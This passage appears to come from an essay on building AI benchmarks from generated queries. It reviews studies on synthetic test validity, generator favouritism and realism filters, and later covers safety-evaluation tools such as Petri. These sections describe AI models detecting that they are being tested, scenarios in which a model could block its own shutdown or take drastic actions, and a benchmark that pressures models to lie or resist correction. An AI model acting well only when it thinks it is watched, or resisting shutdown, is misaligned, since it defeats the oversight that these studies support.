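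The method also worked when the population changed. Models trained on American cancer patients did much worse on British ones, so estimates of their British accuracy based on American test data were off by about 26 points on average. When the generated records were adjusted to match a few known facts about the British patients, the error fell to about 2 points and the models were ranked correctly.

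van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real samples and that generators take skill to tune. They generally did best by adding the generated records to the real ones instead of replacing them.

In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) generated the first 24 hours of vital signs for intensive care patients in 32 groups, each a combination of age, sex and ethnicity, and tested models that predict death or a long stay. In each group, the reference score was computed on 80% of the real patients, and the other 20% served as a small test set. The measure was AUROC, which for predicting death is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

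In the worst case, predicting deaths in the smaller of two hospital databases, the small real sets differed from the reference by 0.142 on average and the generated patients by 0.081. In the other three combinations of database and task, generated patients reduced the error by 33% to 37%. They were closer to the reference than the real sample in 72% to 84% of groups. In the larger database, patients from a weaker generator were closer than the real sample in fewer than half the groups.

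But the generator had trained on the same patients who supplied the reference scores. A hospital with only the small sample could not have trained it that way, so these figures are probably too favourable.

The generator whose patients were hardest for a classifier to tell from real ones did not give the most accurate tests, which is relevant to realism filters. Its tests were more accurate than the small real sample in 52% to 68% of groups. The best generator did much better, though its patients were somewhat easier to tell from real ones.

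There is good reason to doubt that success on tables carries over to free text. In a table, the right answer is a column that the generator learns along with the rest, but someone has to work out the answer to a calendar query, and the generator may get it wrong. Category membership is also a column, so a generated row marked "female, over 70" belongs to that group by definition, while a query written for the "vegan" category can turn out to allow beef. The models tested in these experiments were small predictors unrelated to the generator, whereas a language model may well be tested on queries it generated itself. Finally, 10 calendar queries are the kind of small sample that van Breugel and colleagues warn about.

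### Rebuilding two reading tests

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to rebuild two reading tests that crowdworkers had written. One test, CondaQA, checks whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroyed nearly everything a man called Parsons owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" The test repeats the question with three edited versions of the passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to (the guitar burns too), and one removes it. The other test, DROP, asks questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic.

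Getting valid items took a lot of work. The instructions that had worked for crowdworkers did badly, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts, had the model produce eight questions per passage, and filtered them with further model calls. For DROP, all 16 questions in a trial sample were eventually valid, but in a sample of 100 only about 89% were. (At 95% confidence, 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%.) For CondaQA, the final validity rate was 73%.

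Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and original items side by side. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the originals, and for most types of item they preferred the generated version more often than the human one. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the generated items being simpler and following the guidelines closely, whereas human writers had interpreted the guidelines more freely.

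It was also easier. The table shows five models' results. DROP scores measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human / generated | CondaQA, all four passages right, human / generated | DROP score, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
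| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

Generated items raised the average score by 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o rose from last to first in accuracy and Llama fell from first to last at getting all four passages right.

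I put less weight on the reshuffling than on the difference in difficulty. The percentages in the middle column are based on 43 human-written and 44 generated sets of passages, so Llama fell from 22 sets to 16. A model whose true ability had not changed would show a difference at least that large about one time in six. GPT-4o's 14-point gain in accuracy is harder to dismiss, but is also the most extreme of five.

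Even the difference in difficulty has more than one possible cause. DROP's crowdworkers could submit only questions that an earlier reading model got wrong, so the human test was selected for difficulty by a filter that was not applied to the generated questions. The generated items had also passed two extra checks, one by an author and one by paid annotators, at least two of whom had to agree on each answer. Some of the human items may be hard because they are faulty. Neither test is a sample of what users ask, so a generated item can be easier than a DROP question and still be about as hard as an ordinary query.

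### A rebuilt exam that came out harder

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its software has several language models write questions about documents, with supporting quotations, and discards questions whose quotations do not match the source. It rebuilt seven subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, each from a few Wikipedia pages and for under $2. When eight models took both versions, their average scores were lower on the rebuilt one, but their ranking was exactly the same.

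The averages printed in the paper don't quite match its subject scores. Recalculating them leaves the order intact but makes the agreement look more fragile. The models in second, third and fourth place scored 83.4%, 80.3% and 77.6% on the original questions, and 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3% on the generated ones. The differences on the generated questions are small enough that chance could have reversed the order of these three models.

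The eight models were also easy to rank because their scores on the original questions ranged from 50% for Llama 2 7B to 85% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Almost any reasonable test will rank a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters below a 2024 model with ten times as many. It takes a much better test to separate models a few points apart, such as the five that Gill and colleagues tested on CondaQA, which all scored between 70% and 81%.

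Nor were the generated questions harder across the board. These are the eight models' average scores:

| Subject | Original questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% |

Without social science and world religions, the generated questions come out about one point easier than the originals.

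The social science scores look suspicious. Seven of the eight models scored between 80% and 92% on the original MMLU questions but between 46% and 52% on the generated ones. Hard but sound questions would usually separate strong and weak models more. Models may have had to guess on about 60% of the generated items, which would roughly fit the scores. With a 25% chance of guessing right, a model with 91% on MMLU would score 0.4 × 91 + 0.6 × 25 = 51%, and one with 80% would score 47%. This explanation is inferred only from the pattern of scores, and there may be a better one. In a separate check on questions generated from other documents, human raters found about 85% valid, which is far more than the 40% implied here but still leaves roughly one in seven faulty.

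The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Gill and colleagues removed invalid items by hand, which left valid but easy questions. Shashidhar and colleagues relied on automatic filters, and faulty questions that get past them make a test look harder than it is.

### Search queries

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analysed a search engine test with 82 queries: 51 real ones, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older Google model. People and GPT-4 each judged which passages answered the queries, and the number of observations implies that the analysis covered 35 search systems. This test is closer to the calendar company's problem than the reading tests are, because it includes queries from real users.

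Systems of all types tended to score higher on the synthetic queries. In a regression that controlled for features such as query length, GPT-4's queries raised scores by 0.059 when humans judged the passages. Scores were measured in NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are ranked near the top. Having GPT-4 judge the passages raised scores more, by about 0.207 in the regression's baseline case. When a benchmark's queries and relevance judgments are both generated, the judgments may therefore distort scores more than the queries do.

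The system rankings agreed moderately to well by Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems stay in the same order.

The evidence on query difficulty is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The regression accounts for repeated scores from the same system, but it wrongly treats repeated scores on the same query as independent. Each of GPT-4's 18 queries appears 70 times (35 systems and two judges). If average scores per query had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), comparing these 18 queries with the other 64 would give a standard error of about 0.05, almost as large as the effect.

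Rahmani and colleagues also say that GPT-based systems did especially well on GPT-4's queries. This claim rests on scatter plots, since the regression has no term for the combination of GPT-based systems and GPT-4 queries. The regression did show that GPT-4 as a judge slightly favoured GPT-based systems on one measure of search quality, though not clearly on NDCG.

### How much a test favours its author

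Comparing a model's score on a test it generated with its score on a human-written one isn't enough to measure generator favouritism, because the two tests may differ in difficulty. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the model's score on each test by the average score of a group of reference models on that test. Favouritism is the ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-written one. Suppose a model scores 88% on its own test, where the group averages 80%, and 70% on a human-written test, where the group also averages 70%. The ratios are 1.10 and 1.00, so favouritism is 0.10.

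Across seven models, it averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 70%, those figures amount to about 7 and 4 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible causes. To isolate style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To isolate subject matter, they kept the model's questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of a person. To isolate wrong answers, they kept the human questions but had the model write the answer key. In mathematics, the effects were 0.021 for style, 0.025 for subject matter and 0.092 for the answer key. The answer key also had the largest effect in language understanding.

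In the calendar example, the generator might put the wrong New York time in the answer key for the London call on 20 March. It would then probably make the same mistake when tested and gain a point, while a better model would lose one for giving the right time.

The CondaQA results fit this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated questions, but people supplied the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose by only 3 points, compared with an average of nearly 8 for the other four models.

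However, the human test is an imperfect standard. Some models did relatively badly on almost every generated test, including those generated by other models. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to contamination. Those models had probably seen the public human-written questions in training, so their human-test scores were too high.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, a task with no answer key that could contain errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three translated them. The score is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so −0.5 means that the model ranks half a place higher on its own test.

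An independent program marked translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and the scores were −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When each model also marked the translations of its own texts, the scores were −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55, and every model ranked itself first. If a company uses one model to write a test, mark it and compete in it, that model is likely to win.

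Favouritism was much weaker when the models wrote in English. In a test of general chat, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, although GPT-4.1 still ranked 0.2 of a place higher on its own test. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to models repeating a few patterns of their own in languages they handle poorly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases. Models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did.

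The same may happen in rare categories in English, though nobody in these experiments tested that.

### Do the remedies work?

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce favouritism. They had the generators pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions, and compare answers before settling on an answer key. Finally, they combined the tests from several generators, first weighting them equally and then giving more weight to tests that agreed with the combined result.

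| Remedy | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Comparing answers only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three changes to the items | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| The same, with several generators in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Wrong answers were the main cause, yet comparing answers had surprisingly little effect, probably because it corrected few of them. The share of right answers in the mathematics keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. For calendar queries, a program that calculates the answer from a time-zone database should do much better than a vote among models.

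Using several generators accounted for most of the reduction in favouritism, largely because it diluted each model's advantage. A model's advantage applies only to the items it wrote, so an advantage of 0.10 should fall to about 0.03 if the model writes a third of the test. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators in equal shares and 0.008 with seven. With equal shares, favouritism stayed at 0.021 when the test grew from 50 to 200 items per sub-task, as one would expect of a bias.

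Mixing generators has a limit that this measure can't detect, because dividing each score by the group's average cancels any fault that affects all models equally, such as queries that are too easy. The mixture did make relative results more accurate. In mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94 with all the remedies together.

Xu and colleagues tried a filter instead. From each model's 200 texts, they kept the 50 least similar to its other texts. When the independent program did the marking, GPT-4.1's favouritism was −0.30 on the most repetitive 50, −0.24 on a random 50 and −0.20 on the most varied 50. The random set is the fair comparison for a builder, and relative to it the filter removed only about a fifth of the favouritism for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Claude's favouritism was already close to zero on the random set.

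The simplest remedy is to generate the items with a model that isn't being compared. This won't help if the generator is closely related to one of the models being compared, and it doesn't address difficulty.

### Asking for harder items

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that models are poor at telling which items are hard, so asking a generator for harder items may not help when its items are too easy. They used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admissions test of reading and writing, each with a known level of easy, medium or hard, and set aside 217 for the main test.

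GPT-4.1 got 62% of levels correct at its most favourable setting, the best result among the language models. Newer models did worse. GPT-5.4 identified only 3 of the 65 hard questions as hard and classified 37 as easy, while GPT-5 identified none as hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model underestimates the difficulty of questions it can answer easily. If so, the problem could grow as generators improve.

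Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Having it reason as little as possible also helped. But ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand of the questions, reached 0.63, slightly above GPT-4.1's best result of 0.58.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can judge difficulty, which is related to writing hard questions but different. Their levels also describe difficulty for students, and a question too hard for a 17-year-old may be trivial for a language model. For a benchmark, it is safer to run a few models on the candidate items and measure how often they fail. The builder should then choose items so that the failure rate matches the rate on real queries, since keeping only the items that models fail would also bias the benchmark.

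### Scores, rankings and gaps between categories

Absolute scores on generated items do not match those on human-written ones, and a builder cannot apply a standard correction because the gap varies in size and direction. Generated items were 7 points easier on CondaQA and 21 points easier on DROP, but 8 points harder on average across the seven MMLU subjects.

Rankings hold up better, provided the models differ widely in ability and none of them wrote the test. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each write and mark a test for three weaker open models, all three tests put Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third. But Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude did not produce a consistent ranking of themselves. A ranking from generated items is weak evidence of which of two leading assistants is better when they are only a few points apart, particularly if one of them or a closely related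 model supplied the answers.

Generated questions preserve score differences between categories least well, which is a problem because the usual reason for filling categories is to find a model's weak ones. Social science was the easiest of the seven subjects for the eight models on the original MMLU questions, but the hardest on the generated ones. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between original and generated scores was only 0.30, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Within individual subjects, the correlations calculated from the published scores were between about 0.8 and 0.98, so the generated questions preserved much of the order of the models.

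The calendar company can therefore compare two assistants fairly safely on the same 90 generated queries if the difference is large. Comparing one assistant's score on those queries with its score on real scheduling queries is much riskier. If it gets 60% on the generated queries and 85% on the real ones, the 25-point gap could come from the source of the questions rather than a serious weakness in the assistant. Changing the source moved the social science scores by 36 points for the same models.

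## Tests of realism filters with model judges and human raters

The calendar company wants a filter that throws out "As a marketing professional coordinating with international stakeholders" and keeps "push the delhi oslo boston call back 2h". The filter needs a judge, either a model or a person, that can recognize realistic queries. Researchers have tested both by asking them to tell generated text from real text.

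Much of this work comes from safety testing. Models often detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will seem safer than it is. Safety researchers therefore try to make their tests resemble ordinary use and measure how well they succeed. Most of their tests are long conversations, so the results only partly apply to single queries.

Looking real doesn't guarantee a correct score, either, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their generated hospital patients.

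### Four ways to ask a judge

In the simplest filter, a judge scores one query at a time. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate prompts they had generated for training models. The instructions, paraphrased, were to rate a request's realism from 1 to 10, considering whether the task can be done, whether its assumptions are reasonable, whether it contradicts itself and whether anyone would need the answer. The prompts averaged 8.98, compared with 8.77 for another generated dataset, and most scores in both fell between 8 and 10.

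With scores bunched that tightly, a cutoff of 8 would reject very few prompts. The rubric also mostly measures feasibility and doesn't cover whether a person would phrase the request that way. PiKa's prompts average 424 characters. One requests an "in-depth analysis of non-lethal whale research methods" in the Southern Ocean, a comparison with lethal methods, examples of successful studies, a look at Japanese whaling and an account of how international cooperation could help. A student might need all of this, but few would type such a detailed request. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, so its scores aren't an independent check of their realism.

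A ranking filter, such as EUDAIMONIA's, has the judge rank a generated query and three real ones by how likely it is that a person wrote each, and rejects the generated query only if it comes last. The real queries show the judge what users' messages look like, typos included. But the standard changes with the real queries used, so a stiff generated query can pass because one of the real ones happens to look even stranger.

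Larger rankings, which hide one test transcript among many real ones, have other problems. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* but dropped it because long transcripts overflowed the judge's context window and the judge could find the test by superficial differences. For example, most chats in the WildChat collection are short, so the judge could pick the longest transcript without detecting anything artificial about it.

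They settled on comparing transcripts in pairs. The judge reads two transcripts, is told that one is a synthetic test and the other comes from a real user, and ranks them by realism. They repeat this with many real transcripts, and the realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test as the real one. A judge that can't tell the two apart produces a win rate of 50%, and one that always can produces 0%. A rate well above 50% means that the judge sees a difference but mistakes the test for the real transcript, so it isn't an improvement on 50%.

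In a conversation, a filter can check each turn before later turns build on it, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) does. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another by playing the user and making up the results of any software the tested model tries to use. A short written scenario specifies what to test. Before each of the auditor's moves reaches the tested model, a classifier in effect checks whether the move could plausibly happen in real use, and sends it back for a rewrite if it could not.

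A benchmark builder can do the same with single queries by sending rejected ones back to the generator with a reason. But each round gives the generator another chance to produce something the judge accepts, so a query that passes on its fifth attempt may reflect the judge's preferences more than what users do.

### Putting real queries through the filter

The builder can test a filter by running real queries through it, using ones that the judge hasn't seen as examples. If the filter rejects 40% of the company's generated calendar queries but also rejects 35% of real queries, it can barely tell the two apart.

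The two pass rates together give a limit on how good the generated batch is. Let r be the share of real queries that pass, g the share of generated ones that pass, and s the share of the generated batch that the judge can't distinguish from real queries. Those convincing queries pass at rate r, and the unconvincing ones pass at some lower rate b, so

g = s × r + (1 − s) × b.

Since b can't be below zero, s is at most g/r. If the filter passes 80% of real queries and 48% of generated ones, at most 60% of the generated batch is convincing.

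For EUDAIMONIA's ranking, r follows from the design. A real query ranked against three others from the same source would come last one time in four, so the filter would reject about 25% of genuine queries and pass 75%. Huang and colleagues report that it passed 40.8% of rewrites by GPT-5.4, 36.0% by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.9% by Claude Opus 4.6. By the formula, Claude as judge could have found at most 54% of GPT-5.4's rewrites convincing and at most 39% of its own. These results show no sign that Claude favoured its own writing, since its rewrites passed least often.

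Absolute realism scores need a baseline, which only scoring real data can provide. In *Amalgam*, Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues (2026) generated database records, such as hospital admissions, and had a model score each for realism from 1 to 5 after reading similar real records. Their records averaged 3.8, and those from an earlier method averaged 3.3. Real records that they had held back averaged 4.7, so their synthetic records were 0.9 points below real ones, although they were 1.2 points below a perfect score. The same small model, Qwen3 8B, wrote and judged the synthetic records, which may have raised their average score.

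Some judges confidently reject real material. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The scores clustered near the extremes, and some real coding sessions scored near 0. A filter with a cutoff in the middle of the scale would have rejected them.

The company has only 10 real calendar queries for testing the filter. If the filter accepts all 10, it could still be rejecting 26% of real calendar queries. The company could also run 300 ordinary scheduling queries through it. If the filter rejected 30 of them, the estimated rejection rate would be 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. That estimate applies to calendar queries only if the judge rejects them at the same rate, and judges tend to be more likely to reject unusual requests.

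### What happened when Petri became more realistic

Anthropic tested two changes in Petri 2.0: the classifier that checks each turn, and a round of hand edits to the scenarios. The edits gave the auditor more background so that it had less to invent. The editors added specific names and places, cut wording that implied nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and less conspicuously.

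The measure was how often the tested model stated that it might be in a test. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced this rate by a median of 37.2%, the edited scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative drops, so a model that mentioned testing in 30 of 100 conversations would still mention it in about 16 with both changes. If the two changes worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51% (1 − 0.628 × 0.783), though medians don't multiply exactly. The actual drop is close to that, so each change seems to have removed clues that the other left in.

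A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic expected this unstated suspicion to fall as well but had no firm evidence that it did.

The edits also affected what the tests measured. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after both changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the tempting situations now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed them. A model that doesn't notice an opportunity to misbehave gets the same clean score as one that notices and declines.

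Making a calendar query more natural can also remove what it was meant to test. "Find a 30-minute slot next week for Lisbon, Osaka and Denver" is a little stiff. A more natural version is "can you find us half an hour next week", but it no longer tests time zones unless the assistant can see where everyone is.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (September 2026) measured this trade-off in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They replaced the filter with critique refinement, which uses more compute. The auditor drafts a move, a copy of the tested model criticizes its realism, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The main setup starts with four drafts and revises each twice. Each tested model also judged its own transcripts against real ones.

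| Tested model and judge | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The rows can't be compared because a low rate may come from a perceptive judge or a poorly made test. Realism clearly improved within each row.

The conversations also followed their scenarios less closely over time, according to a separate judge, whose scores fell for all four models. They fell fastest for GPT-5.5, whose critiques took the scenario's goal into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 took over as critic in a small trial of ten scenarios, the conversations got back on topic. Realism still improved among conversations that followed their scenarios as closely as before, so a builder can gain some realism without losing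 adherence to the scenario. But any rewrite for realism means checking again that the query belongs in its category.

### Unrealistic details and unusual situations

A judge can suspect a test because the details are wrong or because the whole situation is strange. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, their work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They call suspicion environment-driven when it comes from details such as fake-looking tool results or a user who doesn't behave like a real user. Task-driven suspicion comes from the request itself, for example when a model gets unusual authority over sensitive research. A test builder can correct the details, but often can't remove the strange situation without losing the test. Anthropic designed Petri's classifier around this distinction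 but found the boundary hard to draw, so the classifier sometimes flags too much and sometimes too little.

Kissane and colleagues ran into the problem with a scenario in which a model learns that a newer version is about to replace it and has a chance to block its own shutdown. The win rate was close to zero even when the auditor could copy from real software and instructions. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and also giving the auditor the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

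In comparisons between real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged WildChat conversations with harmful requests to be less realistic than coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. Realism judges therefore partly measure how unusual a request is, to a degree that varies by judge.

This is a serious weakness for anyone filling a rare category, where many of the good items are unusual. A judge checking for contradictions might well reject "if i leave auckland sunday night do i make my sunday lunch in honolulu", even though the flight crosses the date line and lands on Sunday morning. A request to book a call for 3 am in Lisbon looks like a mistake, but in winter that is noon in Osaka. Such queries are the hardest tests of time zones, and a general-purpose realism filter would be most likely to remove them.

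Souly and colleagues' own experiment suggests a remedy, which is to compare simulated and real sessions that cover the same kinds of task, so that the judge has to rely on the details. They took records of real coding sessions by the institute's staff, had a model summarize the task in each, and ran those tasks through an improved version of Petri. A judge, given one of eight prompts, then saw a simulated session and a real one in random order and had to say which was the test.

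On these ordinary tasks, most of the Claude judges did worse than chance. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. But the judges could still identify simulated scenarios about sabotaging safety research, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes. The near-chance result therefore applies to ordinary coding tasks, which don't need synthetic queries because real ones are common.

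The calendar company should likewise compare its generated calendar queries with real calendar queries, or with similarly odd real queries, and tell the judge not to penalize queries for their time zones. Pairing 90 generated queries with its 10 real ones gives 900 comparisons, but they all reuse the same 10 real queries, so the result would be much less precise than one from 900 independent comparisons.

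### Real materials and realistic prompts

Petri's auditor normally makes up everything the tested model sees. Kissane and colleagues gave it real materials to copy from: companies' standing instructions to their assistants, definitions of software tools, and whole codebases. They ran 50 audits in which a coding assistant had to fix a bug but faced one test that no legitimate fix could pass. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When the judge did recognize an audit, it gave an overly clean transcript as a reason much less often.

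The rise is large, but all 25 real transcripts were coding sessions by one of the researchers, so the result shows that the audits came to resemble that person's work. The library also held codebases closely related to the scenarios, though results were only slightly worse with less relevant ones.

Newer judges are harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran tested models inside real coding programs, such as Claude Code, so that the standing instructions and tools exactly matched real use. Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding scenarios rose from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each reached only 3%. A filter that seemed adequate with an older judge may need recalibrating for a newer one.

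*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) takes the idea further by having the auditor continue a real, public coding session, so that it only has to invent what comes next. EUDAIMONIA applies the same principle to single queries by rewriting real messages.

Better wording alone helped much less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a prompt writer built by researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme. They showed a base model (one not yet trained as an assistant) many WildChat prompts, each paired with a short description, and it learned to write a new prompt from a new description. When the auditor used this tool, the win rate for the first message of a conversation rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The win rate for whole conversations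 did not improve.

The judge's reasoning suggested why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases with the tool, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful subject matter and overly neat stories, in which a troubled user's claims escalated in tidy steps. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful subject matter but rarely an overly neat story. The neat story is therefore the more reliable sign of a test and probably the more useful one to fix.

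For a benchmark of single queries, the 47% is the relevant figure. It is encouraging, but it may be partly because a short text gives a judge little evidence. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested a judge on generated course reviews, typically about 120 words long. The judge distinguished generated from real text with 93% accuracy on whole reviews but only 60% on single sentences. They conclude that each sentence carries a weak signal and that these signals add up over the review.

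Adding up independent evidence from each sentence can't be the whole explanation. A review of that length has roughly seven sentences, and a majority vote of seven independent judgments, each 60% accurate, is right only 71% of the time. Some sentences probably reveal much more than others, or the judge also notices how they fit together. Either way, a realism filter is a very easy test for a six-word calendar query. A harder test would show the judge ten generated queries next to ten real ones, because the judge could then notice patterns that no single query reveals, such as a polite closing question in every message.

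### How the order of presentation changes the result

A model judge comparing two transcripts tends to pick the second as more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 picked test transcripts over real ones 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the test transcript came second than when it came first. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Both ranges come from only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but a 30-point effect is large enough to matter even with so small a sample.

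Suppose a test wins 15% of comparisons when it is shown first and 55% when it is shown second. A builder who always showed the test second would conclude that nobody could tell it from real use. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives 35%. Souly and colleagues' random ordering gives the same result on average.

Even with the order balanced, the measured realism of the transcripts depends on whether judges score them alone or compare them in pairs. When the same judges scored each transcript alone, every test got a lower average score than every real transcript, which implies a win rate of zero. In balanced pairs, the tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Switching between the two methods therefore changed Sonnet's result by about as much as Kissane and colleagues' library of real materials did.

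The increase in win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% is still good evidence that the materials helped, because the judge and the procedure stayed the same. The 32.8% means little outside that set-up. A builder can use win rates to choose between two versions of a generator, but shouldn't adopt a win rate from someone else's paper as the pass mark.

### People preferred the rewrites

Huang and colleagues also tested EUDAIMONIA's filter with human raters. Seven participants each answered two surveys of ten questions. For each question, they saw a real query and a rewrite and chose the one they thought a real person had written. In one survey the rewrites had passed the filter, and in the other they had failed it.

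Participants chose correctly in 20 of 70 answers (29%) for rewrites that had passed the filter and 25 of 70 (36%) for rewrites that had failed. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so people mostly mistook the rewrites for real queries, whether or not they had passed. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least five answers between the surveys about a third of the time, so the test gives little evidence that the filter selects the rewrites people find more natural.

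Huang and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish the accepted rewrites from real queries. But people who saw no difference should be right about half the time, and these raters were wrong in 71% of cases. This suggests that they noticed some difference but misjudged which query was real. If all seven raters saw the same ten pairs, which seems likely, a few odd-looking real messages could account for much of this result.

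Claude ranked most rewrites below all three real queries, while the participants usually preferred a rewrite to the real query beside it. This suggests that Claude was better at detecting rewrites, although the two tasks were different.

One possible explanation is that people have a mistaken idea of how users write, and so find a complete, well-explained message more human than a fragment. This would also explain why people wrote overlong shopping queries for researchers. If these seven people had been the filter, they would have thrown out more real queries than generated ones.

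### What a realism rating leaves out

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, asked people for ratings instead of choices. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios that pressure models to lie, manipulate or resist correction. One hundred participants with AI experience rated 100 of the scenarios on five-point scales, with five raters per scenario. The overall realism score was 4.10.

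That figure averages five ratings, only two of which concern realism. Those two were the lowest, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. The other three measure how clear the user's intent is (4.35), how important it is for an AI to handle the situation well (4.23), and whether the scenario tests what it should (4.17). Making a query clearer can even make it less realistic, since "9am denver osaka time" is an ordinary thing to type but leaves unclear which city's time the user wants.

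Petrova and Burden attribute the moderate plausibility score of 3.9 to deliberate attacks on the model, such as attempts to persuade it to break its rules, which are inherently unusual. They may be right, but the raters saw no real conversations for comparison, so we can't tell whether 3.9 is a poor score or about what real conversations would get.

Even a well-calibrated realism rating doesn't measure difficulty, so the trivial question about Paris and Berlin time would get top marks. Ratings of single queries also can't show whether the whole set has the right mix.

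A filter can bias a benchmark even when every query in it is realistic. Suppose a generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of real calendar queries, 20% of which are odd in some way, such as half a sentence, a pasted email, or a flight that lands before it takes off. The filter rejects 60% of the odd queries and 5% of the ordinary ones. This removes 16% of all queries and lowers the odd share from 20% to 9.5%. If an assistant gets 90% of ordinary queries right and 50% of odd ones, its true accuracy is 82%, but it scores 86% on the filtered set.

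The overall rejection rate doesn't show whether the filter is rejecting the right queries. The builder has to read a sample of the rejects and look for what they have in common. If they are mostly stiff or bloated, the filter is working. If many are short, garbled or about something strange, it is probably removing the kind of query that real users send and generators seldom write. The 10 queries from the company's logs should skip the filter, however unlikely they look to a judge, because users sent them.

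## Observation: generated queries against what real users ask

Three studies published in 2026 compared whole sets of generated queries with human-written ones, and each collected the human queries in a different way.

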